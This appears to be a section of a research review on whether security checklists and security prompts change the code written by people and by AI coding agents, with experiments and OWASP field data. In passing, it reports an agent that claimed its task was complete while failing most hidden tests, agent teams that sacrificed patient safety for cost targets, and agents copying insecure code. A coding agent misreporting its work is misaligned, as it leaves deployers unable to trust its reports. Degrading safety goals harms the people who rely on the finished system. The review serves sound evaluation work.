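People who used the official documentation finished only 40 per cent of their tasks, compared with 67 per cent for those who used Stack Overflow. In both groups, about a third of all tasks, including unfinished ones, ended in code that worked and was secure. But about a third of the Stack Overflow group's tasks ended in code that worked but was insecure, which is a problem for users and not only for the programmer, compared with about 6 per cent in the documentation group.

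Several people who had only the documentation or the books could explain correctly what a secure solution required but, without an example to copy, could not write it. People who could use any source often began with the official pages, then pasted code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Of the 20 relevant Stack Overflow discussions with ready-made code, ten offered only insecure examples, and only three of those ten explained the risk.

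OWASP's longer guides for AI resemble the official documentation in this respect. They are probably right about most things, but a founder with only an hour will search for a command that makes the server run. If the first result leaves the endpoint open to the internet, the founder may well paste it anyway. The founder might instead give the job to a coding agent, and the next section covers what happens when the agent gets the checklist.

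### Reading a code of ethics

Some documents for deployers consist mainly of principles, such as fairness or respect for users. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the closest test of whether such principles affect programmers' decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions.

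The researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at a fictional company. About half read a summary of the ACM code and were told that the code was central to the company's culture. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the dilemmas.

Some of the dilemmas left little room for improvement. For example, nearly everyone refused to take company data home on a personal drive, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics. There was more room in a case modelled on Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which a developer has to decide whether to write software that cheats a test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

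The comparison group in the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, like the one in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, had already received a general reminder, so the result shows only that the document had no detectable effect beyond that of a sentence about ethics. The groups were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which is usually more ethical than what they do under pressure from a manager.

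None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards was willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, it is plausible that developers learn more from a specific disaster than from a principle. A checklist could apply this by adding to each item a sentence about a company that skipped it and what happened next.

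### Four students and a long list

Unlike the experiments described so far, Andriulionis, Ramanauskaitė and Balvočienė (2025), in *Assessing Vulnerability of Students' Programming Projects*, gave programmers a checklist and then examined the code they wrote with it, but they studied only four students, in Lithuania. Each student first built a small web application for tracking sleep, without any security guidance. Two then received a 32-item checklist and two received a 56-item one, and all four revised their applications.

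In a manual review covering nine categories of problem, the average share of applications affected fell from 78 per cent to 14. All four applications had accepted users' input without checking it, and after the revision none did. Three had stored passwords badly, and the students fixed all three. Automated scans gave mixed results. A tool that looks for security problems in code found fewer serious ones, but another that probes the running website gave more warnings, and a third found more programming errors. Andriulionis and colleagues attribute some of the increase to the extra code the security measures required.

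The study had no students who revised their work without a checklist. Anyone who gets a second chance and is told to think about security will probably fix something, and the results of Braz and colleagues suggest the instruction alone could account for much of the improvement. The four students were also the only ones who handed in an optional assignment, so they were probably keen. With two students per list, the study cannot show whether a longer list is better.

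The study does show that people use a checklist unevenly, even after agreeing to work through it. One student applied 7 of 32 items and another applied 26. With the longer list, the numbers were 17 and 38 of 56. The study also shows that beginners with no formal security training can carry out some quite technical items. Two of them used an existing software package to add a standard protection against forged requests. They may have already known about it, but third-year students with little experience of building websites more likely learned of it from the list. This is a small piece of evidence that programmers can learn from a checklist when its items are specific and someone has already built the tool.

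### Which of these a small deployer lacks

The two founders with the customer-support model have probably heard that servers need passwords and that bills can run out of control. If they skip the endpoint key, the spending cap or the written record of versions, it is mostly because they aren't thinking about them. The experiments suggest that a short request would help a good deal with these, provided it comes when they are about to release something. The timing of the request may matter more than whether it has one line or ten items.

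Testing the fine-tuned model is different because the founders need to know which harmful requests to try, how many times to try each, and how many new failures should stop the release. If they don't, they may try five rude questions, see five refusals and tick the item in good faith, like the freelancers who trusted Base64. They would need to know much less if the item came with a file of test prompts, a command to run them and a pass mark. The students' success with copied code and built-in protection makes this look promising, but the prompts would need regular updates to avoid becoming outdated like the 2013 tutorial.

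Removing personal details from the training messages probably calls for both a reminder and an explanation.

Some programmers in these experiments were thinking about security and knew enough to provide it. One freelancer knew that Base64 was the wrong method and delivered it anyway. Another asked for an extra 20 euros to add protection. Several thought the client had to request security, and a reviewer who missed MD5 assumed that there would be "some separate security assessment". A two-person company has no one else to do that assessment, but its founders can easily assume that the model's maker has already done it. For them, the most useful line on a checklist might be a statement that their version of the model is untested and will stay that way unless they test it.

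## Experiments that give the checklist to a coding agent

Many founders now describe the software they want to a coding agent instead of writing the code themselves. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes files, installs software, and runs and revises the code until it works. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68 per cent of whom used coding agents daily.

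A team without safety staff can therefore give the checklist to its coding agent. The founder only has to paste the list into the agent's instructions once. The agent then gets it again with every job, so nobody has to remember a list they read months ago. Unlike many of the freelancers in the password experiments, the agent also probably knows that Argon2 is a deliberately slow way to hash passwords. But the founder may never read the code, and so may not notice if the agent misapplies an item.

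The usual form of such a list is a security requirements block, a fixed paragraph of security demands added to the agent's instructions.

### One paragraph and 400 applications

Andročec (2026) ran the largest experiment with a block of this kind, reported in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. Andročec wrote specifications for 100 web applications, ranging from a page that greets visitors by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, built each application twice, once from the specification alone and once with the block added. Of the 400 applications, 386 built and started without trouble.

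The block opens with a general demand to "Apply OWASP Top 10 best practices throughout" and then becomes more specific. Its demands include:

- "Hash passwords with a strong, salted algorithm (bcrypt or Argon2)."
- "Implement CSRF protection on all state-changing requests." (CSRF, or cross-site request forgery, is an attack that makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend.)
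- "Do not leak stack traces or internal errors to clients."

This Top 10 is OWASP's older list for web applications, not its list for language models, so the block doesn't cover prompt injection or what a chatbot may say.

Andročec then ran the same set of security scanners on every application and counted their warnings, called findings.

| | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
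| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity known flaws in installed packages, total | 198 | 344 |
| Packages declared per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages declared per application, Codex CLI | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The number of findings fell by about a third with the block. The rate ratio (findings per application with the block divided by findings per application without it) was 0.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), adjusted for the application's complexity and language. For Codex CLI alone, it was 0.69. The block reduced findings somewhat more in simple applications than in complex ones, though that difference is less certain.

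The number of packages roughly doubled. A package, or dependency, is ready-made software that an application installs, and the application inherits any known flaws in it. Some of the new packages had a good reason to be there, such as hashing passwords, but others had little to do with the application. Among the JavaScript applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, the agents installed a login or session package in 36 of 38 with the block and 17 of 38 without it. They evidently treated demands about passwords and sessions as requests to build those features.

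Every high-severity flaw that came with a newly added package traced back to one of three packages. One of them, bcrypt, shares its name with the algorithm named in the block. Other packages do the same jobs without the flawed components. The 12 applications that used only those alternatives had no high-severity package flaws, while the 67 that used at least one of the problem packages had an average of 5.1. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this comparison is not randomised, but naming safe packages in the block looks like an easy improvement, which Andročec proposes testing.

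The number of high-severity flaws per installed package was about the same with the block as without it. This suggests that the block did not lead agents to choose worse packages, but a deployer is exposed to the total number of flaws. Most of these flaws are in tools used to build a package during installation, so they would probably be harder for an outsider to exploit than a flaw in the login page.

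### What a scanner counts

Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the findings. A scanner looks for patterns, such as a missing security header (an instruction that tells the browser to block certain attacks) or a package version listed as having known flaws, and some of its warnings are false. For *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of secure coding tasks, researchers manually reviewed 89 warnings from a widely used scanner and found only 44.9 per cent genuine.

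Scanners also miss flaws. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 AI-written programs were exploitable, and six common tools together caught only two of them. They founded the company behind the solver-based detector, and most of the 90 programs were in C, where memory-handling mistakes are much more common than in the languages Andročec's agents used. The result still shows that a clean scan can be very weak evidence that a program is free of some kinds of flaw.

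Andročec used the same scanners on both versions of each application, so errors that affect both equally cannot explain the fall. But more than half of all findings came from a passive scan of the running website, which mostly reports problems such as missing headers and badly configured cookies. The block explicitly requires headers and secure cookies, so it told the agents much of what the test would measure. The count also gives a missing header the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker into the database.

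The experiment is therefore very good evidence that agents carry out quick, specific items when someone lists them, but weaker evidence that fewer of the applications could be broken into. The halving of high-severity findings in the applications' own code supports the second claim, but those findings are also scanner warnings. Andročec also didn't test agents given an equally long paragraph about something else, so part of the change may come from giving the agent more detailed instructions of any kind.

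### Secure code that stops working

An application that does nothing can pass every security test. Experiments that test both whether the code works and whether it resists attack have produced less favourable results.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave models security requirements chosen for each task from Farinha's own manual. In the main run on the benchmark BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the server side of 28 web applications, and the benchmark ran ordinary tests and then real attacks against them. A third condition used BaxBench's own prompt, which names the flaws the benchmark tests for.

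| Out of 28 applications | No security text | Selected requirements | Tested flaws named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 26 | 21 | 27 |
| Worked and resisted every attack | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| Share of working applications that resisted | 65% | 86% | 85% |

The percentage rose from 65 to 86 mainly because five fewer applications worked. The number that both worked and resisted attack went up by only one. In two further runs with a coding agent, that number fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

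Farinha attributes four of the six newly failed tasks to code that was stricter than the tests allowed for, and the other two to programming errors. Given the requirements, the model wrote one application that demanded passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register a user with "pass1". Another application would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. A deployer might welcome the longer passwords, but the same strictness would be a nuisance if it locked out existing customers.

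On a second benchmark of 59 short Python tasks, the number of solutions that passed all security tests rose from 26 to 46. The number that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance (P = 0.109). A language model judged the security tests, and in two cases it passed code that had not run.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, give an example of the strictness clearly doing harm. They asked a model for a function that stores values in a web page's headers, including the user's preferred languages. Without security guidance, all five attempts let an attacker insert extra headers. When the model was given relevant entries from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, its code blocked the attack, but in four of five attempts the code also rejected any user who listed more than one language.

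Their remedy is to have one agent write tests for both function and security before another writes the code, and to accept a repair only if it improves one set of test results without worsening the other. With the same underlying model, this produced working, secure code 6.2 per cent more often than Claude Code did with a security-focused prompt. This gives a small team a good reason to ask the agent for tests along with the security features.

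### Older models and existing code

Blain and Noiseux had five models, most of them old by 2026, write programs for 50 security-sensitive tasks. When the models were instructed to follow security best practices, the share of programs with a flaw fell from 64.8 per cent (162 of 250) to 60.8 per cent (152 of 250). Memory-handling mistakes remained about as common, even though the instruction named one of their main causes. Blain and Noiseux conclude that such instructions are insufficient, which is fair for these models and tasks.

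They also gave the models 89 of the models' own provably flawed programs and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. The test included no sound programs, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored perfectly. Still, the result suggests that models, like the human reviewers in the previous section, can identify more flaws than they avoid unprompted. Asking the agent to review its code after writing it may help more than adding another requirement beforehand.

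Adding a feature securely to existing software seems harder than writing secure software from scratch. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from real open-source projects in which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability. They tested three kinds of security text on an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Security text | Worked | Worked and secure |
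|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks the likely risks from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The actual risk named | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even naming the exact risk made only about six more of the 186 solutions secure than a general reminder did. When the agent picked the kinds of weakness itself, it chose an average of seven per task and still often missed the relevant one. More specific text therefore added little to a general reminder. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the general reminder itself, because every group received some reminder.

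Wang and colleagues did include such a group in RealSec-bench, where five models each wrote 105 Java functions for existing projects. Five guidelines based on OWASP's advice raised the average share of functions that were both working and secure from 5.14 per cent to 5.71, or three more functions out of 525. GPT-4.1 wrote nine such functions with the guidelines and six without, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from five to three, and its share of working functions fell from 16.19 per cent to 9.52. The guidelines often led to code that would not compile. The models had only one attempt at each function, whereas a coding agent would normally see the error message and try again.

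### Why the results disagree

Andročec's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are considerably newer than any model in SusVibes or RealSec-bench. A more capable model can do more with the same instruction. *SecureVibe* (2026) finds that GPT 5.6 Sol planned, wrote and tested suitable protections more often than the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B. A deployer who uses a small open-weight model as its coding agent should probably expect less from a block than Andročec found.

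The problem persists in newer models. Sun and colleagues gave recent agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The agents' solutions were secure 35 percentage points less often, on average, when that code was insecure. A general security hint reduced this copying but did not stop it. When asked about the flawed code afterwards, the agents usually replied that they had followed an existing example.

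The starting point helps to explain why the task matters. Andročec's agents started with an empty folder, so they received the block just as they were choosing how to handle passwords, cookies and errors. In an existing project, someone has already made those choices, and the remaining flaws tend to be in the logic of a particular feature. Andročec offers this explanation too. This suggests that two founders will get the most from a block when the agent first builds their server. If they ask for a refund feature six months later, the old code may influence the agent more than the block does.

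The experiments also use different measures of security. Suppose an application goes from 20 findings to 13, and one of the remaining 13 lets an attacker read the database. The number of findings has fallen by 35 per cent, but the application still fails a test for any successful attack. A third measure, the share of working applications that are secure, can rise just because fewer applications work, which largely explains the rise in Farinha's main run.

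Nobody has varied model, task and measure one at a time with the same block, so how much each contributes is unknown. The results are compatible with the view that a recent agent building something new will follow a specific list, and that this removes many routine weaknesses without reliably making the product secure.

### When several agents share the work

Larger jobs often go to a team of agents. This is a problem for the checklist because each agent can assume that safety is another's responsibility, as people in organisations sometimes do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers.

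In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, to see which the agents would sacrifice. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and much smaller for two weaker ones.

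Across the models, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification for everyone raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The specification alone worked less consistently across models. Group chats, reviews of each other's work (even those focused on safety), and telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not reliably close the gap.

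The two measures seem to have worked differently, which is the most useful result for anyone writing checklists. With a safety lead, agents more often tested the finished system, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. The document hardly changed how often they tested, and apparently just made them more cautious in their own part of the work. The measures ranked similarly in a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy, but the link with testing was weaker.

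All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model classified their behaviour after being given each run's result. The document was also written for the specific task, unlike a general OWASP list. Even so, the experiment supports asking the University of Oxford's question about a named owner, and suggests that agents need a named owner too. A two-person company could more simply give the whole job to a single agent.

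### Secure code and safe answers

The sepsis experiment is unusual because it measured what the finished system did to simulated patients. The other experiments examined code, which can be secure even if the chatbot gives false or dangerous answers.

An agent with a checklist could do a good part of the ten items on the two founders' list. It can put a key on the endpoint, fix the software versions and make refunds wait for a person's approval. Request limits are a particularly good example. In Farinha's main run, 16 of the 28 programs written with the requirements contained some limit on requests or resources, compared with none of the 28 written without them. (This was a search for the relevant code, and nobody checked that the limits worked.)

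There seems to be no experiment in which a checklist prompted a coding agent to test whether fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals. The closest work is *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), in which agents examine a fine-tuned model for risks introduced during training. A lead agent reads the transcripts of several audits, investigates further and assigns a risk level, with evidence. Auditing is these agents' only task, and they have detailed instructions for it. A coding agent given "test the model's refusals" as one of ten checklist items might do it superficially, as a hurried founder might.

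The founders would also need to see the results for themselves. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a one-page rules file with four coding agents, and one agent reported its task complete while failing most of the hidden tests. With the saved test prompts and a pass mark, a founder could check their own agent's report in a few minutes.

### Who adds the paragraph

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the security text, so the results are evidence about fidelity (what agents do with a checklist) but not about uptake (whether a deployer would give an agent one).

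Many developers keep a file of standing instructions for their coding agents. This would be the natural place for a security requirements block, but few developers write about security there unprompted. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, of which 14.8 per cent contained anything related to security. It also cites a study of 12,110 rules files for the code editor Cursor, in which about 4.4 per cent of the instructions concerned security. Some of these developers may have had other protections, and most had probably never been offered a ready-made block.

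Pasting in a paragraph is much less work than going through a checklist by hand, so uptake could be higher if OWASP or a model's maker published a paragraph ready to paste. Nobody has tested this with small deployers. The makers of coding agents could also include the paragraph by default, since Andročec's results show that their agents can already follow it. The two founders would then get it, along with any extra packages it brings, without having heard of a checklist.

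## What field records show about OWASP lists and secure-coding guidelines

OWASP published its first list of web security risks in 2003, so records of how its lists are used outside experiments go back more than twenty years. These records measure different things, though people often call them all evidence of adoption. Downloads show that a list gets attention, and a mention in a company's security policy shows that the company says it uses the list, but neither shows that the company's software has fewer flaws.

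### Attention and declared use

The 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications received 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, and the OWASP project that produces it has more than 30,000 LinkedIn members. Both figures measure attention. OWASP presents the downloads as a sign of demand from organisations putting AI applications into production, but it does not report how many came from deployers, and the project's members also include researchers, technology suppliers and government staff. The download total is also small compared with the three million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. One team can download a model many times, so the two download figures don't give a rate of uptake, but they aren't evidence that most deployers have the list.

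Attention to a guideline can be reported as adoption, and later sources can repeat the claim. In *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training*, Šmarjov (2020) wrote that OWASP's recommendations were "being widely adopted globally", based on more than 1,800 forks, or copies, that GitHub users had made of one OWASP project. Making a fork takes one click, so the count may show only attention. Braz and colleagues later cited Šmarjov when they described such practices as widely adopted.

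Declared use is somewhat better evidence. A company may name OWASP in its policy, a supplier may sort a scanner's warnings under OWASP's headings, and a founder may write "follow OWASP" in a coding agent's instructions. The 2026 list makes such declarations easier because, according to Invicti, an appendix maps its ten risks to nine other security frameworks. People who declare that they use the list have at least decided that it matters, but they may have done none of the work it calls for. In the password experiment by Hallett and colleagues, more than half of the developers who said they had consulted a standard scored zero.

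Šmarjov summarises a study of five Norwegian start-ups, all of which had heard of the web Top 10 or were using it. The researchers tested the companies' applications for the listed flaws and found fewer in the companies that knew the list best. Start-ups are the group most like small AI deployers, but five companies are far too few to rely on. Knowing the list may also just be a sign that a company employs an experienced programmer.

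### The web Top 10 from 2003 to 2025

The same kinds of flaw keep appearing on OWASP's web list, which might suggest that the list has failed. Three of them have been there in some form since the beginning:

- Injection: the application runs an attacker's input as a command, for example when text typed into a search box becomes part of a database query.
- Cross-site scripting: an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser.
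- Broken access control: users can see or do things they should not, such as opening another customer's order by changing the number in the web address.

| Edition | Injection | Cross-site scripting | Broken access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6th | 4th | 2nd |
| 2004 | 6th | 4th | 2nd |
| 2007 | 2nd | 1st | 4th and 10th, as two narrower entries |
| 2010 | 1st | 2nd | 4th and 8th, as two narrower entries |
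| 2013 | 1st | 3rd | 4th and 7th, as two narrower entries |
| 2017 | 1st | 7th | 5th |
| 2021 | 3rd | Part of injection | 1st |
| 2025 | 5th | Part of injection | 1st |

The OWASP Top Ten always ranks ten kinds of flaw, so the list would look the same if every kind became half as common. Broken access control could reach first place because it became more common or because other flaws declined faster.

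OWASP also changed the categories. In 2007, it replaced broken access control with two narrower entries, then merged them back together in 2017. In 2021, it moved cross-site scripting into injection, which fell from first place to third even though it now covered more.

Testing and data collection changed too. Before 2021, OWASP mainly asked the organisations supplying its data for figures on some 30 types of weakness. It then dropped that restriction and received data on almost 400. Automated tools are also better at finding injection than broken access control, because a tool can try a malicious input on any website but has no information about which customer is supposed to see which order. More testing by people could therefore move access control up the list even if the software stayed the same.

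OWASP's ranking takes into account how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how much damage it does, as well as how common it is. At the company Šmarjov studied, outside testers reported 522 valid flaws between 2015 and 2019. Injection, first on the 2017 list, accounted for 8 of them, while broken access control, fifth on the list, accounted for 193. The low injection count may mean that the company was good at preventing injection or that the testers often missed it.

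A flaw's removal from the OWASP list does not prove that the list worked. OWASP dropped cross-site request forgery in 2017 after finding it in only about 5 per cent of applications, and credited defences built into programming frameworks. The makers of those frameworks may have added the defences because of the list. If so, the list helped many programmers who had never read it, but a survey of who follows the list would not count them.

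Judging the list's effect requires absolute figures, and the available ones are hard to compare. In OWASP's 2021 data, the average weakness in the access-control category affected about 3.8 per cent of the applications tested for it, compared with about 3.7 per cent in the 2025 data. The similar figures are weak evidence of no progress, because the 2025 category covers more types of weakness and different organisations may have tested different applications.

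Counts of publicly reported vulnerabilities are even harder to interpret. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) quotes industry figures showing that they grew by 463 per cent in ten years. The amount of software and the number of people searching it for flaws also grew, so the average program may have become safer or more dangerous. None of these figures separates teams that used an OWASP list from teams that did not.

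### Seventy-eight projects at one company

Šmarjov's master's thesis makes that comparison. Braz and colleagues repeat its claim that a new flaw is 2.92 times as likely when developers do not follow OWASP's checklist.

The company had operations in Estonia and about 300 software engineers. From 2015 it ran a private bug bounty on HackerOne, a service companies use to pay outsiders who find flaws in their products. In 2018 it introduced OWASP's secure coding checklist, with its 202 requirements unchanged. Šmarjov identified 78 web projects the company finished before 2020, checked which had a completed checklist, and traced the reported flaws to the projects that had introduced them.

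| | Projects | Projects with a reported flaw | Odds of a reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 45 | 10 (22%) | 10/35 = 0.29 |
| Checklist not completed | 33 | 15 (45%) | 15/18 = 0.83 |

The 2.92 figure is an odds ratio (0.83 divided by 0.29), though Šmarjov calls it a likelihood. The probability of a reported flaw was only about twice as high without the checklist (45 per cent against 22). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, calculated from these counts, runs from about 1.1 to 7.8. If one more project with a checklist had received a report, the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

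The thesis is useful because it measures flaws that outsiders found in a working product over a long period, which few studies of checklists do. All the projects belonged to the same company, and the same group of testers could attack them. Projects with a checklist averaged 0.4 reported flaws, compared with 1.1 for those without one, and the flaws testers found in them were less severe on average.

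But nobody assigned the checklist at random. Developers volunteered for projects, and Šmarjov acknowledges that volunteers may be unusually keen. A team with time to go through 202 requirements probably also had time to test its code. Larger projects also have more code, and so more places for flaws, whether or not they use the checklist.

Šmarjov also excluded checklists that were empty and those that staff admitted marking as done without considering each requirement. Excluding them makes sense when testing whether a carefully completed checklist helps, but it makes the result a poor guide to what happens when a company simply requires the form. Šmarjov did not verify the answers on the remaining checklists.

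Testers also had more time to find flaws in a feature released in 2018 than in one released in late 2019. If teams completed the checklist more often as they got used to it, the projects with a completed checklist would have fewer reported flaws partly because they were newer.

Security training showed a similar pattern. Testers found flaws in 24 per cent of projects whose leader had taken part in an exercise on defending servers, and in 46 per cent of the others. Training does not seem to explain the checklist result, because training and checklist use were not significantly correlated. The difference in average flaws between projects that did and did not use the checklist shrank only from 0.74 to 0.63 when Šmarjov adjusted for the number of trained developers and their share of the team. Still, two such different measures had almost the same apparent effect, which may be because both were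 partly signs of a well-run project.

### Security scores of open-source packages

Open-source software allows much larger comparisons because anyone can inspect how a project works. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool called Scorecard that checks a project's public repository for up to 18 security practices, such as reviewing changes before accepting them and publishing instructions for reporting flaws. Scorecard rates each practice from 0 to 10 and combines the ratings into an overall score. Although Scorecard is not an OWASP list, it has an advantage over most records of checklists because it relies on traces of what people did and doesn't require anyone to fill in a form.

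Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages. They expected packages with better scores to have fewer vulnerabilities, but each extra point on the overall score was associated with half a vulnerability more. The relationship was weak, and the score accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between packages.

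The study drew its packages from vulnerability databases, so every package already had at least one reported vulnerability. The result therefore can't show whether a practice kept other packages free of reported vulnerabilities. The study also compared each package's current score with all the vulnerabilities ever reported for it, and some projects may have improved their practices because of earlier vulnerabilities.

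Zahan and Williams tried to fix these problems with data on 146,951 JavaScript packages, including many with no known vulnerabilities. They counted only still-open vulnerabilities, in each package's own repository and in its dependencies. They also adjusted for popularity, size, age, developer activity and the number of dependencies. This time, packages with higher overall scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. The result held when they matched high-scoring packages with otherwise similar low-scoring ones.

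The second study is better designed, but its main result is partly circular. One of Scorecard's 18 checks is whether a project has known, unfixed vulnerabilities, so having fewer of them raises a package's overall score. Zahan and Williams appear to have used the overall score with this check included. By the tool's published weights, going from ten open vulnerabilities to none would raise a typical package's score by about 1.3 points, a large difference when about 90 per cent of packages score 3.6 or less.

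The size of the effect is also unclear. Zahan and Williams interpret their estimate as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point, but estimates from the kind of statistical model they used normally describe a proportional change.

Their results for individual practices avoid the circularity because they leave out the vulnerability check. Among matched packages, active maintenance, protected code branches (settings that restrict who can change the main version of the code) and a declared licence were each associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. Code review was associated with more, perhaps because reviewers find and report more flaws. A licence sets legal terms and cannot remove a vulnerability, so its association is probably a sign that careful maintainers do many things well.

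The study also found that about 75 per cent of the packages scored zero for code review and 86 per cent scored zero for branch protection, although both practices are widely recommended and branch protection is mostly a matter of settings. Some maintainers work alone and have nobody to review their changes. A solo developer who fine-tunes a model would have the same problem, although two founders could review each other's code.

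### How staffing could explain both results

Better-staffed teams are more likely to follow security practices, and they may also write better code for other reasons, so a useless checklist can look effective. Suppose a company has 40 well-staffed projects and 40 thinly staffed ones. Testers find a flaw in 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, and the checklist makes no difference to either rate. If most of the well-staffed teams complete the checklist and most of the others don't, flaws will be less common in the projects that completed it.

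| | Well staffed, with a flaw | Thinly staffed, with a flaw | All projects with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Checklist not completed | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Among projects with similar staffing, the checklist had no effect. The odds ratio of 2.3 in the last column, for projects that skipped the checklist, makes it look useful because it doesn't account for differences in staffing. A similar difference could explain much of the result at Šmarjov's company.

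Staffing can also push the figures the other way, because well-staffed open-source projects tend to have more users. Suppose a popular package has four flaws and an obscure one has eight. If outsiders find three-quarters of the flaws in the popular package and a quarter of those in the obscure one, the databases will list three flaws for the popular package and two for the obscure one, so the better package will have the worse record. Zahan and colleagues suggested that popularity might explain their own result. The packages in their study averaged 72 million downloads a year.

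This second effect was probably smaller at Šmarjov's company because the same testers could examine every project. Staffing could therefore make practices look helpful in one study and harmful in the other, even if their real effect was the same.

There is some direct evidence that resources matter. *O$$ Security* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found that better-funded open-source projects tended to have moderately better Scorecard results. DFRLab has only moderate confidence in this finding, and the link may arise because donors prefer projects that are already well run. Zahan and Williams also name resources and expertise among the factors they could not measure.

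How quickly projects replaced dependencies with known vulnerabilities also varied with their resources. Among about 22,000 packages with suitable data, those with higher scores took an average of 75 days longer than similar packages with lower scores. But in projects that were larger or newer, or had more contributors, higher scores went with faster replacement. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may be a burden for small, old projects. If so, a two-person team that copies a large company's whole list could delay an urgent update by spending time on paperwork.

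The checklist at Šmarjov's company may still have helped, and a modest benefit is plausible. Braz and colleagues found that just telling reviewers to look for security problems helped a great deal, and a form that developers must complete before release could do the same. But the figure of 2.92 should not be used to predict what another company would gain.

### How OWASP ranked the risks of language models

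Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks of language models by practitioners' judgement alone. For the new edition, it weighed their vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a security company. Automatic classifiers sorted the incidents by type. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the ranking.

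The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and that weighting can change which risk ranks higher. In an invented example with scores from 0 to 10, one risk gets 10 from the voters and 1 from the incident data, while another gets 3 and 9. The first ranks higher with OWASP's weights, 7.75 to 4.5, but the second would rank higher with equal weights, 6 to 5.5.

There are good reasons to give the vote more weight. Companies keep many incidents private, and people who defend these systems every day may know about attacks that never reach a database. A single year of records can also be unusual. But practitioners may vote for the risks their profession talks about most, which are not necessarily the ones that hurt customers.

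Misinformation is the clearest case, since it ranks seventh on the OWASP list but near the top by incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice includes requiring answers to be based on current, authoritative sources. For two founders with a customer-support assistant, a wrong answer about a refund is probably a more common problem than a deliberate attack. If they start at the top of the list and run out of time after three risks, they won't get to misinformation.

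The vote and the incident data matched much more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Both therefore support limiting the assistant's tools and having a person approve refunds. They also matched on sensitive information disclosure, which ranked second. This is good evidence that both risks belong on the list, but it does not show that OWASP's recommended measures reduce them.

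OWASP is already redrawing the categories on its LLM list, as it did on its web list. The entry on leaked system prompts now covers any hidden text the model receives, and the entry on poisoning now includes subverted fine-tuning. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth although its scope grew. These changes will make it hard to compare ranks in 2026 with those in 2030, as earlier changes did for injection and access control on the web list.

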